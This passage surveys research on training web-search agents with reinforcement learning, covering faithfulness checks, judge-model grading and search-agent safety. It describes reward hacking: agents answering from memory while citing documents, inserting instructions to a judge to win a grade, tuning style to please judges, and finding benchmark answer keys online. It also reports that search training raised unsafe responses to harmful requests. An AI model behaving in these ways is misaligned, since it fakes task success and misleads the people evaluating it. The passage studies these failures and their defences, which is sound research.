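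A judge accepted an average of 67.4% of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers across seven datasets, compared with 60.2% for the retrained DeepResearcher. When Ma, Huang and colleagues added an irrelevant tool, the Proof-of-Use agent's score on a set of biomedical questions fell by 1.7 points, while the original DeepResearcher's fell by 7.1.

The test checks whether the agent's verdict on the documents changes, but not whether its answer does, so an agent could learn to label documents accurately and still answer from memory. The fourth step also gives the agent more reward when a plausible passage persuades it, even if the passage is false, which is risky to teach a system that will read the open web.

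Two of the three scores also don't depend on whether the answer is correct, like the rewards that failed for Verma and in QuarkMedSearch. Proof-of-Use may have avoided this failure because the agent first imitated GPT-5 rollouts, or because the swap test is harder to satisfy than a formatting rule. The published experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reasoning that ignores the evidence

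In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured a related problem by reading rollouts instead of altering them. They checked three links in the chain from reasoning to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and a program checked the third by searching for the answer string in the last piece of reasoning. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 passed these checks.

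| Check | Natural Questions (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The query follows from the reasoning before it | 93.5 | 81.7 |
| The reasoning after a search uses what the search returned | 68.5 | 56.4 |
| The final reasoning contains the answer | 80.8 | 77.4 |

The queries usually made sense in context, and the weakest step was using the results. The figures depend on the method, however. When a language model trained to recognise logical support did the third check, the pass rates fell to 58.3% and 46.1%.

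Accuracy is a poor measure of whether an agent's reasoning uses the search results or contains its final answer. A version of Search-R1 trained with an added format reward answered 48.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 48.0% for the standard version. But its reasoning used the search results only 24.1% of the time and contained the final answer only 3.2% of the time. Both rates would also be low if the agent had almost stopped writing out its reasoning.

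Rewarding retrieval doesn't guarantee that the agent will use what it finds, either. DeSA's first training stage rewards finding the gold answer, to reduce faulty searches, but the larger DeSA agent used its search results in only 25.5% of cases on Natural Questions.

The Amazon researchers added these checks to the reward in a method called VERITAS, which scores each link during the rollout. Compared with Search-R1, VERITAS improved the use of retrieved information by around 14% and the support for the final answer by around 7.7%. Accuracy rose along with these measures of faithfulness.

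Reading a rollout can't prove what caused the answer. VERITAS would reward an agent that settled on an answer from memory and then wrote a paragraph referring to the documents. A stronger test would combine the two methods by replacing the decisive document with one that supports a different answer and checking whether the agent's answer changes.

### Answers that suit the judge

A judge model penalizes differences in wording less than token-F1 does, but the agent could learn to manipulate its grades. The crudest way would be to include an instruction to the judge in the answer. Nong and colleagues guard against this by telling their judge to treat the answer as untrusted data and ignore any request in it for a particular grade. They don't report any attempts by their agent to do this.

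A subtler risk is that the agent learns a style that the judge scores highly. The Proof-of-Use results may be an example. Its agent, which was trained partly on a judge's verdicts, had the highest judge score on all seven datasets but the highest token-F1 on only four, although the paper says it consistently led on both measures. On TriviaQA, the original DeepResearcher had a slightly higher token-F1 (78.4 versus 77.6) but a lower judge score (85.0 versus 89.6). DeepResearcher was trained on token-F1, so each agent did relatively better on the kind of measure used in its training.

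This doesn't mean that either agent fooled a judge, because judges accept correct answers written as full sentences, while token-F1 gives them lower scores for the extra words. Wan and colleagues also tried a second company's judge, which helps rule out the quirks of a single judge. But different judges may share weaknesses, and only people checking the answers against the evidence could rule that out.

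### When the web contains the answer key

An agent that searches the live web may find the benchmark itself. Public datasets list their questions next to the gold answers, and other sites can copy them. An agent that pastes the whole question into a search engine might find such a page and finish after one search.

An answer-based reward would reinforce this. Suppose one rollout finds the dataset's page and copies the answer, while another finds the original sources but misreads a date. The first earns 1 and the second 0, so training makes the agent more likely to paste in the question or search for the dataset by name. This habit would raise scores on a test of public questions but wouldn't help a user whose question isn't in any dataset.

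An agent's chance of finding a benchmark's answer key depends on the questions and the collection it searches. A fixed copy of Wikipedia is unlikely to contain one. DeepResearcher trained with live search on questions from public datasets, so its training could have rewarded finding an answer key. Most of QuarkMedSearch's training questions were newly written, so there would be few published answers to find. But its medical benchmark includes questions from two public tests, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. The developers kept the benchmark's main names out of the training data, which prevents memorising but wouldn't stop the agent from finding an answer key during the test.

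Developers can block sites that host datasets, discard any page that repeats a long stretch of the question, and compare scores with and without these filters. This risk follows from how the reward works, but developers would need a record of the pages agents opened to know how common the behaviour is.

A similar worry applies to science problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined cases where a model reaches the right answer by guessing or trying candidates instead of deriving it. Across 11 models, they flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They conjecture that rewards for matching the final answer encourage this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a proof and giving up never earns the reward.

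They don't claim to have shown that training causes the behaviour, and they didn't train any models. Some of their results complicate the idea. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini, but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between the two latest versions of Claude Opus they tested. If newer models had more of this kind of training, we would expect a rise in every family from the conjecture alone.

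### Harm that the reward leaves out

An agent can do what its reward measures and still become worse in another way. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) trained agents as in Search-R1, with exact match on ordinary questions as the reward, and then gave them harmful requests. A judge model decided whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on two sets of these requests, the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and StrongREJECT.

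| Model | 3B, RRB | 3B, StrongREJECT | 7B, RRB | 7B, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.8 | 31.3 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Search, before training | 39.8 | 52.7 | 29.1 | 27.3 |
| Search, after training on exact match | 51.4 | 63.5 | 32.4 | 36.3 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same training raised exact match on TriviaQA from 45.5% to 54.9%. The agent got better at answering questions, so it wasn't gaming the reward, but the reward included nothing about safety.

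Access to search accounts for much of the increase. On RRB, search added 12.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, and training added another 3.3. But search had little effect on an untrained 14-billion-parameter model. On a third set of requests, designed to get around a model's safeguards, the two smaller models were unsafe more than 80% of the time without search, and neither search nor training had much effect on that rate.

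The queries partly explain how search causes harm. A model that would normally refuse to explain how to kidnap someone might instead search for "kidnapping cases in New York 2024", perhaps meaning to warn the user about the legal consequences. If the results describe how the crimes were carried out, the agent may repeat those details. Unsafe responses were more common when the agent searched, and more common still when a query was unsafe. These are correlations, and the worst requests probably lead to both unsafe queries and unsafe answers.

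Zhan and colleagues retrained the agent on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests. For a harmful request, an unsafe response earns a penalty and a safe one earns 1 to 4 points for helpfulness, so refusing everything isn't the best strategy. Each query also earns its own reward:

$$r_t=\eta^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t)\qquad\text{for } t\le K$$

Here $v$ is positive if a judge rates the query safe and negative if not, $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for later queries, and $K$ is the largest number of queries that can earn a reward. Without these limits, an agent could accumulate reward by repeatedly sending harmless queries. The program attaches each reward to the end of the query that earned it, so PPO's critic can distinguish safe from unsafe queries in the same rollout.

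The new reward cut the rate of harmful responses by over 70% on average across the three sets, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same as with exact match alone. Further tests suggest that the query reward contributed to the safety improvement. But the judge that scored the safety tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, also supplied the safety labels in the reward, so part of the drop may come from the model learning that judge's standards.

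In the paper's example of the intended behaviour, a user asks how to write a phishing email that will get someone's bank details. The agent searches for how to identify a phishing email and explains the warning signs. It deliberately searches for something other than what the user wanted to know, and the designers count that as success in this case.
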